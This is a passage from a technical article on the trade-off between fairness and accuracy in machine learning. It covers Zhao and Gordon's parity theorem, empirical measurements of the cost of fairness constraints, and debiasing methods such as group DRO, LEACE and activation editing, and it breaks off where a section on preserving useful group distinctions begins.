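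If the groups are equally large, the best possible probe guesses group membership correctly with probability (1 + d)/2, so d is 0.10 if that probe is right 55 per cent of the time. If a company then uses the representation for a task with base rates of 60 and 40 per cent, its error rates for the two groups will add up to at least 10 percentage points. If a developer removes all group information from a representation, d is 0, and the error rates of anyone who later uses it for a task with unequal base rates will add up to at least the full difference between those base rates.

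The developer can avoid this by aiming for equalized odds instead. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) train two adversaries to guess a person's group, one on people with positive labels and the other on those with negative labels. If the representation has the same distribution in both groups within each label, every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds. With a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f in both groups, the gap in approval rates is (t − f) × |p₀ − p₁|. This can be as large as the gap in base rates, so the theorem no longer rules out a perfect model. Accuracy can still fall in practice. On an imbalanced dataset, their method was the only one tested that equalised the groups' overall error rates, and it was less accurate as a result.

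### A classifier that reaches the minimum

The 2022 version shows how to build a classifier that satisfies demographic parity and whose errors add up to exactly the minimum. The procedure starts with a perfect classifier for each group and changes some of its answers at random. If group 0 has the higher base rate:

- in group 0, keep each positive prediction with probability (p₀ + p₁)/(2p₀) and make the rest negative;
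- in group 1, make each negative prediction positive with probability (p₀ − p₁)/(2(1 − p₁)).

Suppose each group has 100 people, of whom 60 are qualified in group 0 and 40 in group 1. To equalise approval rates, the model approves each qualified person in group 0 with probability 5/6 and each unqualified person in group 1 with probability 1/6. On average, approvals fall from 60 to 50 in group 0 and rise from 40 to 50 in group 1, with ten errors in each group.

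This classifier is useful mainly as proof that no higher minimum is possible, since few employers would want to reject ten good applicants by lottery. It assumes that the inputs determine every label exactly, and it needs the protected attribute at the time of each decision. Zhao and Gordon leave open whether a model without the attribute could do as well. The classifier minimises the sum of the two groups' error rates, but not necessarily the share of all decisions that are wrong. If group 1 is a tenth of the applicants, the classifier gets 10 per cent of all decisions wrong, compared with 2 per cent for an employer who approves 60 per cent of each group.

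The 2022 version also covers more than two groups and more than two kinds of label. With yes-or-no labels, the best common approval rate is the median of the base rates. For three groups with base rates of 60, 40 and 30 per cent, it is 40 per cent, and the three groups' error rates add up to at least 20 + 0 + 10 = 30 points. If a lender sorts people into more than two categories, such as "approve", "refer to an officer" and "decline", the minimum generally has no formula, but linear programming can find it quickly.

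### When error rates become more equal

Zhao and Gordon also prove a more encouraging result, about the difference between the groups' error rates:

|Err₀ − Err₁| ≤ (n₀ + n₁) + d + m

Here n₀ and n₁ are the error rates of the best possible classifier for each group, which are above zero when the inputs do not fully determine the label. The distance d now applies to the model's input, which can be a representation. The last term, m, is how often the two best classifiers disagree, measured in the group where they disagree less. Removing group information from a representation reduces d, which can bring the error rates closer together if the labels are predictable and nearly the same rule works for both groups.

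The guarantee is weak when base rates differ. The inequality holds for every classifier, including one that approves nobody. That classifier is wrong about exactly the people with positive labels, so its error rates are p₀ and p₁. The right-hand side therefore can't be smaller than |p₀ − p₁|, however good the representation. Equal error rates are also less demanding than equalized odds, since a model could have equal error rates while wrongly rejecting a tenth of one group and wrongly approving a tenth of the other.

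### The Adult experiment

Zhao and Gordon tested their results on the Adult census data, with sex as the protected attribute. They trained a neural network with three hidden layers on 30,162 people and tested it on 15,060 others. They also trained an adversary to predict each person's sex from the network's last hidden layer, and a setting called ρ controlled how much weight they gave to defeating it. The results are in percentages or percentage points.

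| ρ | Overall error | Sum of men's and women's error rates | Difference between them | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7 | 27.5 | 11.5 | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 27.8 | 11.6 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 11.2 | 2.8 |

Men's and women's base rates are 19.7 points apart, so under exact parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 19.7 points. The ordinary model's error rates already add up to 27.5 points. The theorem therefore doesn't require any extra loss of accuracy on this dataset, and the losses in the table need another explanation.

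At ρ = 5, the loss in accuracy is small. The gap between men and women in positive predictions falls by 15.7 points, while overall error rises by 0.9 points, or about 136 more mistakes in the test set. Predicting a low income for everyone would be wrong 24.6 per cent of the time, so the network loses about a tenth of its advantage over that rule. The paper does not list men's and women's error rates separately, but they can be calculated from their sum and difference. Women's error rate rises more, from 8.0 to about 9.5 per cent, while men's rises from 19.5 to about 20.1 per cent.

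Raising ρ to 50 narrows the gap by only another 0.4 points and adds 3.5 points of error. At that point the network has lost about half of its original advantage. Parity itself probably did not require most of this last increase in error, although Zhao and Gordon present the rising errors as consistent with their theory. The penalty in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* left a gap of 2.1 points on the Adult data with an error rate of 17.0 per cent. The two experiments differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the lost accuracy at ρ = 50 comes from the training method.

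The difference between men's and women's error rates barely changed, and it was larger at ρ = 50 than at ρ = 5. A reviewer of Zhao and Gordon's conference paper saw an extra line of results and noted that it continued the pattern for error but not for equal error rates. Zhao and Gordon attribute this to noise in the data and differences between the best rules for men and for women. Their guarantee is weak here anyway, because with these base rates its right-hand side is at least 19.7 points.

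### The minimum is not the actual cost

Parity can reduce accuracy even when the ordinary model's error already exceeds the theorem's minimum. In the toy lending data, the base rates are 26 points apart and the ordinary model's error rates add up to about 56 points. The theorem therefore requires no extra error, but parity still lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

How much accuracy is lost depends on how certain the model is about the people whose predictions have to change. Suppose an employer must approve 20 more people in group 1, and each of the 20 nearest the threshold has a 45 per cent chance of being good. Rejecting them all produces 9 errors on average and approving them all produces 11, so the change adds 2 errors. With a perfect classifier, it would add 20. In general, reversing the best prediction for someone with a calibrated score of r adds |2r − 1| errors on average. This is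 nearly zero for scores close to one half, so the first few changes reduce accuracy very little. If scores are spread evenly near the threshold, changing twice as many predictions adds about four times as many errors.

Xian, Yin and Zhao (2023), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, derive the lowest possible error under demographic parity for any number of groups and labels, including when the inputs do not fully determine the label. They treat the problem as moving every group's scores to a common distribution with as little change as possible, and derive a method for adjusting a finished model's scores. The result applies to classifiers that may use the protected attribute and may decide some cases at random. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, develop methods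 for minimising error under several fairness measures, including demographic parity and equal opportunity. Developers can use such methods to estimate how much accuracy they would lose by enforcing parity on their own data, provided that the model's scores are good estimates of the true probabilities.

Zhao and Gordon's theorem concerns demographic parity, not equalized odds, which a perfect model satisfies whatever the base rates. Their comparison of it to an uncertainty principle can therefore make it sound broader than it is. Errors in the theorem are also measured against the recorded labels, so if those labels are biased, some of the errors may be correct decisions. Zhao and Gordon say their result is compatible with Blum and Stangl's proof about biased labels, which relies on assumptions about how the data became biased.

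The theorem also can't help anyone decide which patterns are harmful. It uses only the base rates and the gap in predictions, so the minimum error is the same whether a lender's model relies on income or on the spelling of applicants' surnames.

### The dispute over whether the trade-off is real

In *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, Poe and El Mestari (2023) reject the view that accuracy and fairness conflict only because researchers choose to frame the problem that way. They attribute this view to Cooper and colleagues, among others. Differences between groups, they argue, exist in the population before anyone writes down an optimisation problem, so reframing the problem can't remove them. They cite Zhao and Gordon's theorem as one estimate of the resulting loss of accuracy. They add that machine learning is least useful where group differences are largest, because the more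 closely the outcomes have to match a target, the less they depend on the data, until a quota would work as well.

This reply is sound for demographic parity if the labels are right. But Poe and El Mestari also claim that all the fairness measures in the field express a single idea, similar outcomes for different groups. Equalized odds does not require similar outcomes, since a perfect model satisfies it even if it approves 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other.

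A different objection concerns the data used to measure accuracy. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) studies equal opportunity when half of each group is qualified, so unequal base rates have no effect. In its example, qualified people in both groups average 4 on an exam, while unqualified people average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 around each average. The most accurate pass marks are 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. At these marks, 2.3 per cent of qualified people in the privileged group fail, compared with 6.7 per cent in the disadvantaged group. Lowering the second pass mark to 2 gives qualified people the same chance in both groups, but raises the error rate in the disadvantaged group from 6.7 to 9.1 per cent because more unqualified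 people pass.

If unqualified people in the disadvantaged group also averaged 0, a pass mark of 2 would be the most accurate for everyone and satisfy equal opportunity. Dutta and colleagues prove that "ideal" data of this kind always exist, and argue that developers should measure accuracy against them. However, the proof constructs these data mathematically and does not establish that they describe real people better than the recorded scores do. One could construct them even if the records were accurate.

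Their practical suggestion, to collect another input, is easier to apply. It reduces the conflict if the new input helps distinguish qualified from unqualified people in the disadvantaged group better than the existing inputs can alone. Suppose a second test, with independent errors of the same size, averages 2 for the group's qualified members and 1 for its unqualified ones. Using both tests lowers the group's best error rate from 6.7 to 5.7 per cent and reduces the gap between the groups.

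### How large the cost is in practice

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured the cost in four programs that can help only a limited number of people. The models chose:

- 500 people in Johnson County, Kansas, for mental health outreach meant to keep them out of jail;
- apartment buildings in San Jose, California, for safety inspections;
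- 10,000 students in El Salvador at risk of dropping out;
- 1,000 school fundraising projects in the United States at risk of failing.

The first three came from work with government agencies. The fourth was a realistic exercise with public data.

All the ordinary models missed a larger share of the people in need in some groups than in others. Among people in need in the jail program, for example, they found white people at a rate about 50 per cent higher than non-white people. The researchers used past data to set a separate threshold for each group, so that the program would reach the same share of people in need in every group, and then tested the thresholds on later data. The thresholds greatly reduced the disparities, and the share of chosen cases that needed help changed by less than 1 percentage point in all four settings.

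The result doesn't contradict Zhao and Gordon, because the researchers equalised true positive rates instead of selection rates. It shows that a fairness measure can reduce accuracy only slightly even when the initial disparity is large. This may be because the people who gain and lose places are borderline cases with similar chances of needing help. Suppose a program with 500 places moves 50 of them from one group to another, and that the people who lose places had a 50 per cent chance of needing help, compared with 46 per cent for those who gain them. The program then reaches two fewer people in need, so the share of places that go to people in need falls by 0.4 percentage points. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses of accuracy in programs with room for many more people and where the inputs predict need much less well in one group. They found no such increase when they varied the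 number of places in the jail program.

A more recent study, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026), found a wider range. It applied a standard tool for setting group thresholds to eight evaluations in areas such as lending, healthcare and education. Accuracy fell by between about 1 and 16 percentage points, depending on the model and the data. Part of this fall came from a change of goal rather than from the fairness constraint, because the tool set thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to positive and negative cases, instead of ordinary accuracy.

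The same study shows the adjustment is sometimes not worth making. The adjustment narrowed the gap in positive predictions in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and data where the gap had been above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 5. In the other five combinations with large gaps, the adjustment did narrow the gap when Narla excluded very small groups or set the thresholds on separate data. The tool also makes some decisions at random, like Zhao and Gordon's optimal classifier, and gave different results on identical runs until Narla used the same random numbers each time.

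In some applications, accuracy and fairness improve together. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) examines property tax in the United States, where local officials estimate each home's value and tax it in proportion. Estimates based on too little information tend to be too close to the local average. If a home worth $100,000 is valued at $130,000 and one worth $500,000 at $450,000, a 1 per cent tax takes 1.3 per cent of the cheaper home's real value and 0.9 per cent of the more expensive one's. These errors disproportionately overtax people who are not white, because they are more likely to own cheaper homes.

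The researchers used 26 million sales from 95 per cent of US counties to simulate better valuation models. Adding information about the homes made the estimates more accurate in most cases, and in more than 99 per cent of those cases the tax also became fairer. This result differs from Zhao and Gordon's theorem partly because a perfect valuation model is perfectly fair by the measure used here, whereas a perfect model fails demographic parity whenever base rates differ. However, Smith and colleagues show mathematically that a more accurate model can make the tax less fair if its estimates vary less from home to home.

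Current methods could also be much improved. In an unrepresentative 2019 survey, only 16 per cent of assessors' offices used statistical valuation models. Smith and colleagues estimate that adding public census data would significantly improve both accuracy and fairness in hundreds of counties.

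## Removing a pattern by reweighting data, editing activations or giving instructions

Adversarial training requires a second model and careful tuning. A developer can instead change how much each training example counts, edit a trained model's internal representations, or tell a language model to ignore group membership. The choice depends largely on whether the developer has group labels and access to the model's internals.

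### Training for the worst-off group

Much of the research on reweighting uses the Waterbirds picture set, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training pictures show 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A model that used only the background would classify about 95 per cent of these pictures correctly but get every bird on the less common background wrong. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which here is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model does worst.

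Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimises the loss of the group that currently has the highest:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and L_g for the average loss in group g. The training procedure also gives each group a weight. When it draws an example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the group weights so that they add up to 1. It then adjusts the model in proportion to that group's weight. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, one update for each group with η = 1, which is far larger than a real setting, changes their weights to 0.27 and 0.73. The model then learns mostly from the group with the higher loss, until another group's loss becomes the highest.

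With the usual settings, group DRO can fail to improve worst-group accuracy at all. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour, worst-group accuracy was 41.1 per cent with both ordinary training and group DRO. A large network can memorise every training picture, so every group's loss falls to nearly zero, leaving no worst group to favour. Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorisation by penalising large weights or stopping training early. With a strong penalty, group DRO reached 84.6 per cent on the worst group in Waterbirds. Ordinary training with the same penalty reached only 21.3 per cent, because a network that cannot fit all the pictures fits those in the large groups.

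The table shows worst-group accuracy after Sagawa and colleagues had tuned each method.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Drawing equally from every group | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Sampling equally from every group is simpler and gave most of the benefit on the image datasets, but it failed on MNLI's sentence pairs, apparently because it overemphasised the rarest group. Both methods need a group label for every training example.

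### Retraining only the last layer

A model that relies on the background of a picture may still have learned to recognise the bird in it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network in the ordinary way on their own version of Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8 per cent on normal pictures and 93.7 per cent when they replaced the background with plain grey. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5 per cent. Even when the background had matched the bird in every training picture, worst-group accuracy was 38.4 per cent on normal pictures and 94 per cent on grey backgrounds.

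The last layer of such a network adds up the features that earlier layers have computed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it uses a bird feature b and a background feature g, each +1 for water and −1 for land, and answers "waterbird" if b + 2g is positive. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so it is misclassified. On a grey background, g is 0 and the same bird scores 1, so it is classified correctly. The network computes the bird feature correctly but gives it too little weight. If the developer changes the rule to 2b + 0.2g, the waterbird on land scores 1.8 and is classified correctly.

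Kirichenko and colleagues made this change by replacing the last layer with a logistic regression fitted to a small set of pictures in which all four groups were equally large. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent on Waterbirds, from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent on CelebA, and from 55.6 to 70.1 per cent on a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Average accuracy fell by about 4 to 5 points on each dataset. The method matches group DRO on most of these tests and needs group labels only for the small set.

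Retraining only the last layer can't add a feature that the earlier layers have not learned well. When an object's texture and shape conflict, a standard image network classifies it by shape only 21 per cent of the time. Retraining the last layer on pictures without their normal texture raised this to 34 per cent, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81 per cent.

Waterbirds is also an easy case because the background has no bearing on which bird is in the picture. In the toy lending data, however, group membership helps to predict repayment. Suppose the lender retrains the last layer on a set with equal numbers of repayers and defaulters in each group. In the original data, 76 per cent of group 1 repay, so balancing subtracts log(0.76/0.24), or about 1.15, from that group's score. The weight on group membership falls from 0.7 to about −0.45, so the model still uses group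 membership, but in the opposite direction. It now approves about two thirds of the repayers and a third of the defaulters in each group, which is close to equalized odds, and its accuracy on the original population falls from about 72 to about 67 per cent.

### When nobody has labelled the groups

Some methods use a model's mistakes to try to identify the neglected group. Just Train Twice trains a model, records which training examples the model gets wrong, and trains again with extra copies of them. Its published worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 86.7 per cent, but its developers used group labels to choose the settings. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, repeated the test without any group labels and got 71.2 per cent, compared with 69.1 per cent for ordinary training.

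Newer methods do much better. The team's own method, MARLA, gives more weight to held-out examples to whose true label the model assigned a low probability. It finds the few directions in the representation along which those examples vary most, and learns a small correction to the model's output using only those directions. MARLA reached 90.1 per cent on Waterbirds without group labels, and Diverse Prototypical Ensembles reached 91.0, both close to group DRO's result.

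Results on medical records were less encouraging. For patients in an international registry of acute heart disease, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.3 per cent. Just Train Twice lowered it to 67.2, and a method that reweights the last layer by the size of the errors lowered it to 52.7. MARLA reached 94.2, but that gain is within the variation between runs. A hospital that adopted one of these methods because of its results on bird pictures could make its model considerably worse.

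A model's mistakes are also ambiguous. It may give the recorded label a low probability because the person belongs to a neglected group or because the label is wrong. If raters have overlooked good applicants in one group, a method that concentrates on apparent errors may give those false rejections more weight in training.

Group DRO can make a model worse for groups missing from the developer's list. Suppose there are three equally large groups but the developer has labels for only two. Model A is wrong about 10 per cent of every group, while model B is wrong about 5 per cent of each labelled group and 40 per cent of the third. Ordinary training would select A because it makes fewer errors overall, and group DRO would select B because it makes fewer errors on the labelled groups. Gourabathina and colleagues proved that leaving out some group always makes this possible, unless the ordinary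 model was already the best by group DRO's standard. But it doesn't always happen. On toxic comments, group DRO with labels for only one identity still had a worst-group accuracy of 63 to 67 per cent across all identities, compared with 48 per cent for ordinary training.

A model that resists unreliable clues can still treat groups unequally. Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, studied TabPFN, a model for tables of data trained on millions of artificial tables generated from causal graphs. They added an input that correlated with the label in training and reversed the correlation in the test. On a heart disease dataset, a fine-tuned TabPFN was still right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for logistic regression. But when they removed many women with long working hours from the Adult training data, TabPFN's average gap in positive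 predictions by race and sex was 23 points, compared with 16 for an older method that was equally accurate.

### Training on ties

Data on which answers people prefer rarely come with groups to balance. Two answers can differ in length, flattery, layout and many features nobody has listed. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in unwanted features. The developer adds these pairs to the ordinary data and picks the "winner" of each at random.

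Let m be the amount by which the model scores answer A above answer B. If people preferred A, the training loss is −log σ(m), so a larger m is better. For a tie, either label is equally likely and the average loss is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

which is lowest at m = 0. Suppose that A contains two more flattering remarks than B and that the model adds 0.5 points for each. Then m = 1 and the loss is 0.81, compared with 0.69 at m = 0. The answers are equally good, so their quality contributes nothing to m. In a model that simply adds up weighted features, training can reduce the loss only by cutting the weight on flattery. The same holds for a feature that nobody has noticed, provided that some tied answers differ in it.

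Collecting more ordinary comparisons does not have this effect. If flattering answers win more often or tend to be better, flattery still helps predict the winner, no matter how many pairs are collected.

The model learns nothing from ties for which m is already zero. Moya and colleagues therefore ran the model on a pool of ties and kept those with the largest m in either direction. They tested this on a small Llama model that had to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and other features determined which hotel was better. Seven irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, were associated with better hotels in training and worse ones in the test. With 500 selected ties, the model was right 92.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.6 per cent for 500 ties chosen at random. In another test, where the irrelevant feature was the number of emojis, the figures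 were 68.4 and 59.3 per cent.

The experimenters could make reliable ties because they had decided what made a hotel good or an answer preferable. For real answers, someone has to judge whether two are equally good. A rater swayed by flattery may call a weak, flattering answer equal to a better plain one, and training on that pair would teach the model to ignore a real difference in quality. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct ties for natural data.

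### Erasing a direction from the representation

Editing leaves the training data alone and changes the representation Z that a finished model computes. Many methods assume that the model encodes an attribute such as gender along a direction, so that a weighted sum of the numbers in Z is higher for one group than for the other. *Null It Out* (2020) removes such directions by iterative nullspace projection:

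1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the representation.
2. Subtract from every representation its component along the classifier's direction.
3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat until no linear classifier predicts the attribute better than chance.

One round is usually not enough because several directions can each carry part of the information. But each round removes a dimension, and *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that repeated projections eventually reduce the representation to zero. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, along the difference between the two groups' averages, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method. The single projection also changed the similarities between other words less, although the iterative method did better on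 one test of stereotyped associations.

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that calculates the edit in one step. The method rescales the representation so that all directions are uncorrelated and have the same spread, removes the direction along which the group averages differ, and then reverses the rescaling. This gives the two groups the same average representation, which is both necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear predictor from doing better than guessing. LEACE changes the representation less than any other linear edit that achieves this. The developer needs group labels to calculate the edit but not to apply it to new cases.

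The guarantee covers only linear predictors and the data used to calculate the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to photographs of faces, using four image models and 85 pairs of facial attributes. It measured how much of an attribute remained by the probability that a classifier rates a random person with the attribute higher than a random person without it, where 0.5 is guessing. On the data used to calculate the edit, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5. On new photographs, a linear classifier scored about 0.54 to 0.55, but a small neural network scored 0.86 to 0.90.

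Word vectors had shown the same weakness earlier. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two methods for removing gender bias from them. Both greatly reduced the bias as their designers had defined it, but Gonen and Goldberg could still recover it from the distances between supposedly neutral words. For instance, "nurse" can lose its component along the line from "he" to "she" and still lie close to other occupations that people associate with women. They concluded that developers should not trust such methods to produce gender-neutral models.

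### Moving everyone to the midpoint

A hidden attribute that a determined analyst can recover may still have little effect on a model's decisions. For a résumé screener, the effect on decisions is what counts. Karvonen and Marks, whose tests had found racial and gender gaps in interview decisions, tried to remove them with affine concept editing. At each layer, they averaged the model's activations (the numbers that make up its representation) over artificial examples that signalled each group. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction u of length 1. They then edited each activation vector v:

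v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the position of v along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions.

Suppose one group averages +2 along the direction and the other −1, so the midpoint b is 0.5. The edit moves an applicant at 2.6 down by 2.1 and one at −1.2 up by 1.7, so both end at 0.5. Their positions along every direction perpendicular to u stay the same. Setting everyone to zero would be simpler, but if the group averages were 52 and 49, later layers would receive a value far from any they normally process. The midpoint, 50.5, would be within the normal range. In early trials, setting the value to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

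Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for race and gender at every layer and every word fragment. The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to under 1 percentage point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all of them, including tests where instructions alone had left gaps of up to 11 points. They derived the directions from examples that signalled race through names, but the edit also worked when the only clue to race was the candidate's college. Unlike deleting inputs, this doesn't require anyone to list the proxies in advance.

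The edit lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings that had shown no bias, it changed the overall share of applicants accepted by at most 1.8 points.

These results are the best evidence so far for editing a hiring model, but they only measure whether two versions of a résumé get the same answer. The résumés had no record of who deserved an interview, so the study could not test whether the edited models choose better candidates. It covered only Black and white men and women, and most of its prompts had no detailed job description. An employer who rents a commercial model usually can't edit its activations.

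If the developer knows each person's group, a gentler edit can remove only the difference between the group averages, which keeps the distances between people in the same group unchanged. In the example, if the groups are the same size, the applicant at 2.6 moves to 1.1 and the one at −1.2 moves to 0.3. *LEACE* proves that this is the smallest change that removes the linear relation. But the edit has a serious drawback when the attribute is related to the task.

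### Instructing the model

Instructing a model requires no training, group labels or access to its internals. Karvonen and Marks tested four instructions, which worked well with simple prompts. One briefly reminded the model of discrimination law, and another gave a longer warning about legal consequences. A third asked the model to check its hidden assumptions, and the fourth set out principles of fair hiring.

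The four instructions were unreliable with more realistic prompts. The gap averaged over the instructions was as large as 12 points, and it reached 15 points for some combinations of model, context and instruction. A more detailed instruction is therefore not a reliable remedy.

An instruction leaves the information in place and relies on the model to disregard it. The gaps favoured Black candidates and women, so the models were not simply ignoring the warning and following an old prejudice against them. An employer who strengthened the warning could not predict which way the gap would move.

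Instructions are still useful because they are easy to add and worked in the simple settings. An employer who can't edit the model can include one if matched-pair tests on the real prompt confirm that it works. An instruction is less suitable as the only safeguard for important decisions.

### When useful and harmful information overlap

An attribute that is related to the task can be hard to erase. A study by He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which treats that condition. Among patients with a tube, 88 per cent had a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without one.

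A perfect diagnostic score would be 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. It would contain no information about tubes beyond the diagnosis, but it would average 0.88 among patients with tubes and 0.11 among the rest. LEACE requires those averages to be equal. Giving everyone the same score would make them equal but remove all information about the diagnosis. Subtracting 0.77 from the score of every patient with a tube would also make them equal, but a patient with a collapsed lung would then score 0.23 with a tube and 1 without. Anyone who knew the diagnosis could then use the score to infer whether the patient had a tube, which the original score would not have revealed. He et al. proved that if the task and the attribute are associated, erasing the attribute from a linear score across the whole population must either remove the linear information about the task or leave information about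 the attribute among people with the same task label.

In the experiment, LEACE did some of both. The table uses the same scale as before, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| | No edit | LEACE | Edit within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

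After LEACE, the linear model was worse at detecting collapsed lungs in patients with tubes than in those without, the reverse of the original pattern. Subtracting the difference between group averages was less effective than LEACE at hiding the tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a neural network could detect the tube more easily from the edited image representations than from the unedited ones.

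The last column shows a version of LEACE that He and colleagues designed for this problem. It makes the averages equal among patients with the same diagnosis instead of among all patients, much as equalized odds replaces demographic parity. It recovered about three quarters of the linear model's loss and hid the tube about as well as LEACE did. To use it, the developer needs labels for both the task and the attribute, and enough cases of every combination; only 170 of the images showed a tube without a collapsed lung. On the face photographs, it helped only when the two attributes were strongly associated.

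Reweighting can also weaken useful patterns along with harmful ones. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained an image model's last layer on objects with shuffled backgrounds, the model did better on unusual backgrounds but slightly worse on ordinary photographs, where the background is evidence about the object. Similarly, a model told to ignore a group may also ignore facts about that group that it needs to answer correctly.

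Suppose an employer is hiring an interpreter, and the model encodes speaking Spanish and being Hispanic along a single direction. Moving every applicant to the midpoint of that direction hides the skill along with the ethnicity. Reweighting can separate them only if the data include Hispanic applicants who do not speak Spanish and Spanish speakers who are not Hispanic. An instruction to consider the language and ignore the ethnicity describes the right goal, but the employer would need the same kinds of applicant to test whether the model follows it. Like the pictures of waterbirds on land, these cases separate two features that usually occur together, and a developer who has none has to collect them before choosing a method from the table.

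| Method | What the developer needs | When to consider it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Group labels for all training data | The relevant groups are known before training | It can harm a group missing from the list |
| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set with group labels, and access to the representation | The model has learned the useful feature but gives it too little weight | The useful feature is missing from the representation |
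| Reweighting by the model's errors | Reliable task labels | Nobody knows which groups the model neglects | It can amplify wrong labels or do worse than ordinary training |
| Tie training | Pairs of equally good answers that differ in unwanted features | The model learns from people's preferences | Raters may misjudge which answers are equally good |
| LEACE | Group labels for a sample, and access to the representation | Others will use the representation in linear models, and the attribute has little to do with the task | Neural networks can recover the attribute |
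| LEACE within each task label | Labels for both the task and the attribute | The attribute is strongly associated with the task | Rare combinations may have too few cases |
| Affine concept editing | Examples that signal each group, and access to activations while the model runs | A language model's decisions change with cues to group membership | It can reduce other abilities, and useful information along the same direction is lost |
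| Instructions | Control of the prompt | The developer cannot change the model | The bias can return when the context changes |

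## Checking that useful distinctions survive

Debiasing can also stop a model from making distinctions it should make. In 2024, Google apologised after its Gemini model generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) cite this case and report two of their own from January 2025, both with prompts that told the model not to rely on stereotypes. When they asked for actors to play the last emperor of China, Gemini's suggestions included Benedict Cumberbatch, who is white and British. When they asked whether the American army could require more push-ups of a man than of a woman, Claude wrongly answered that both had to meet the same standard.

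### Tests that a group-blind model can pass

Most fairness tests cannot detect this kind of error. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for language models and found that a model could pass 32 of them by ignoring group differences. In one of these, DiscrimEval, the model makes yes-or-no decisions about people who differ only in age, race and gender, and any difference between groups counts as discrimination. That is reasonable for loans and jobs, but DiscrimEval also includes decisions about going on a date, where few people would ignore age and gender.

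Wang and colleagues also sort benchmarks by what would make an answer right:

- **Descriptive** tests ask about facts, such as which groups are over-represented in an occupation.
- **Normative** tests ask for a value judgement, such as who should get a loan.
- **Correlation** tests measure associations without specifying whether the model should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be. A tester might compare how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as".

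A wrong answer on a descriptive test is a factual error, and giving the model reliable documents may correct it. An answer on a normative test is wrong only relative to some value, which the tester should state. More than half of the benchmarks in the review were correlation tests, which have no right answer until someone chooses a standard. A model that associates women with shopping may be repeating a stereotype, but it needs to know the association to recognise the stereotype in someone else's writing.

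Wang and colleagues therefore built four descriptive and four normative benchmarks, with 16,000 questions in total. Half the questions in each benchmark call for different treatment and half for equal treatment. For example, a shop that bans headwear could refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but American law generally requires it to accommodate a hijab. Many questions reword the same situation, and the legal benchmark's 1,000 questions of each kind come from 66 situations.

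### Two scores that can move in opposite directions

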